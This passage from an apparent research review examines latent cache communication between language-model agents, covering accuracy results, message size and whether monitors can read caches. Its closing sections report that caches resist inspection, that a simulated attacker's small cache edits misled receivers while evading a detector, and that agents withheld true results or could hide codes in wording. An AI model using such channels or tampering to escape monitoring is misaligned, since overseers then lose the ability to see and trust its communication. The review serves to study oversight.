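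The conflict with the original results remains unexplained. Even a Qwen3-8B agent working alone scored 53% on medical questions in one study and 75% in the other, so the studies' settings must differ in ways that affect more than communication.

### Does the receiver use what the sender knows?

Receiving a well-formed cache can also improve results, whatever the cache contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving receivers the cache from a different question. In one task, only the sender saw a list pairing four made-up names with four made-up words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,500 questions correctly with the right cache from LatentMAS, but got only 24% right with a cache from an irrelevant list. The right cache therefore conveyed the information the receiver needed, but putting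 the list in the receiver's prompt as text also gave 100%, and each answer contains only 2 bits.

On school mathematics, which the receiver could do alone, accuracy was 93.7% with either the right cache or the wrong one. On medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4, so the receiver needed a normal cache but not necessarily the right one. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found a mixture of the two effects. On a harder mathematics test, latent messages raised Qwen3-4B's score by 15 points, and 8.3 of those points remained when the message came from a different problem.

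The size of a channel is also a poor predictor of what information reaches the receiver. Cheng and colleagues ran the name-and-word task on a released version of Cache-to-Cache for larger models. Receivers scored 23.0% with the right cache and 22.7% with the wrong one. With KVComm, which sent 11 of the model's 36 layers, they scored 31.6% with the right cache and 22.6% with the wrong one. LatentMAS sends all the layers and reached 100%, but the methods differ in too many ways to attribute its higher score to channel size.

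### Accuracy at seven message sizes

Rossi and colleagues provide the best evidence on message size. Three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a fourth answers a question that requires about ten facts from those articles. In their method, CacheBack, each sender measures how strongly its model's attention links the question to each part of its text and sends the highest-scoring parts. The researchers varied the share sent from 1/128 to 1/2. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on 50 questions.

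| Share sent | Answers present in messages | Partial-credit score | All answers right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 60% | 70% | 23% | 106 s |
| 1/64 | 76% | 76% | 30% | 108 s |
| 1/32 | 86% | 82% | 45% | 121 s |
| 1/16 | 92% | 81% | 46% | 131 s |
| 1/8 | 94% | 84% | 50% | 156 s |
| 1/4 | 96% | 84% | 55% | 192 s |
| 1/2 | 96% | 83% | 45% | 284 s |
| Written report | 90% | 78% | 41% | 612 s |

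The all-or-nothing score rose by half between 1/64 and 1/32, while the partial-credit score rose only from 76% to 82%, as in the example of the safe that opens only with all ten facts. Above 1/32, returns diminished. Three of the four model families did worse with half than with a quarter, although Gemma 4 kept improving slightly, reaching 62% when it received everything. With only 50 questions, these differences are uncertain. Even the 14.7-point lead over written reports at 1/4 has a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 28.

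The senders' choice of passages mattered as much as the amount they sent. When Rossi and colleagues had them select passages for an unrelated question, keeping the share at 1/16, the all-or-nothing score fell from 46% to 23%. Senders given the right question got the same score with one-eighth as much text.

CacheBack sends passages from the articles as the vectors that represent individual tokens before the model's first layer. Rossi and colleagues note that senders could transmit the token numbers instead, which would make the messages 75 times smaller and let the receiver reconstruct the same vectors exactly. Only 40 latent steps per sender have no equivalent in text. CacheBack therefore mostly lets agents quote long passages without generating them. At 1/4, each sender passes on at least 10,000 tokens. The comparison with written reports does not show that internal states work better than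 text, because no agent sent the same passages as text alone.

Other methods also discard much of the cache. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending a single layer, and *KVMARK* (2026) describes one that keeps 10–20% of the positions.

None of these experiments involved learning across generations. The closest is a chain in which four agents read successive parts of a long document and passed selected passages along so that a fifth could answer one question. Qwen3-8B scored 43%, 38%, 45%, 42% and 47% with limits of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 positions per message, compared with 39% for text. The scores show no visible threshold, and the differences are small for 50 questions. A longer chain that exchanged caches would still face limits on message size, because if every agent passed on everything it had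 received and read, the total would eventually exceed the context window. In the Wikipedia task, three complete caches already left Qwen3-8B too little room to answer.

### Can people still read the messages?

A person or a monitoring program can read a text message between agents directly, but needs a decoder to inspect a cache. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that produces text from an agent's latent steps. But the receiving agent acts on the cache, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss something that matters.

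Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, trained a small network to answer questions about the contents of caches. In an artificial test with Qwen3-4B, it judged with 99.5% accuracy whether a given fact was in the cache, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then replaced some caches with versions in which one fact differed from what the sender had stated publicly. Their system detected 93.1% of the replacements by comparing each cache with the sender's public statement, with false alarms on about 5% of genuine caches.

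This is strong evidence that caches can be read, but the reader only chooses among answers listed in advance, so it would not discover an unexpected plan. Information can also become harder to find as latent steps accumulate. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the scientific subfield of a question from the planner's internal states in Qwen3-8B. Going from one state to 20 raised the classifiers' score from 44 to 62 out of 100 when the planner wrote text, but lowered it from 47 to 23 when the planner used latent steps.

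Deliberate tampering is a harder problem. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how their system worked and changed each layer of the cache by at most 1% of its overall magnitude. In 71% of cases, the receiver gave the attacker's chosen answer and the check raised no alarm. The reader compresses a cache before examining it, so it misses some changes. Receivers act on false caches. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the wrong list of names and words, about 64% of its answers matched that list.

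Text can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that models' written explanations can omit factors that influenced their answers, and that monitoring written reasoning can become less reliable when training optimises against it. In the group searches by Zheng and colleagues, agents rarely reported false results but withheld many true ones, and a monitor reading only the messages could not have noticed the omissions. Readable messages therefore do not guarantee honesty, but they let a monitor see every word the receiver gets, although agents could hide a code in their choice of words. With a cache, the monitor first has to work out what the agents communicated.

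Ramesh and Li see a fundamental tradeoff between keeping messages readable and preserving information. They suggest translating an activation by observing what it leads a receiving model to believe. CacheBack offers a partial way around this tradeoff because its senders could transmit most of their messages as ordinary text passages that a monitor can read.
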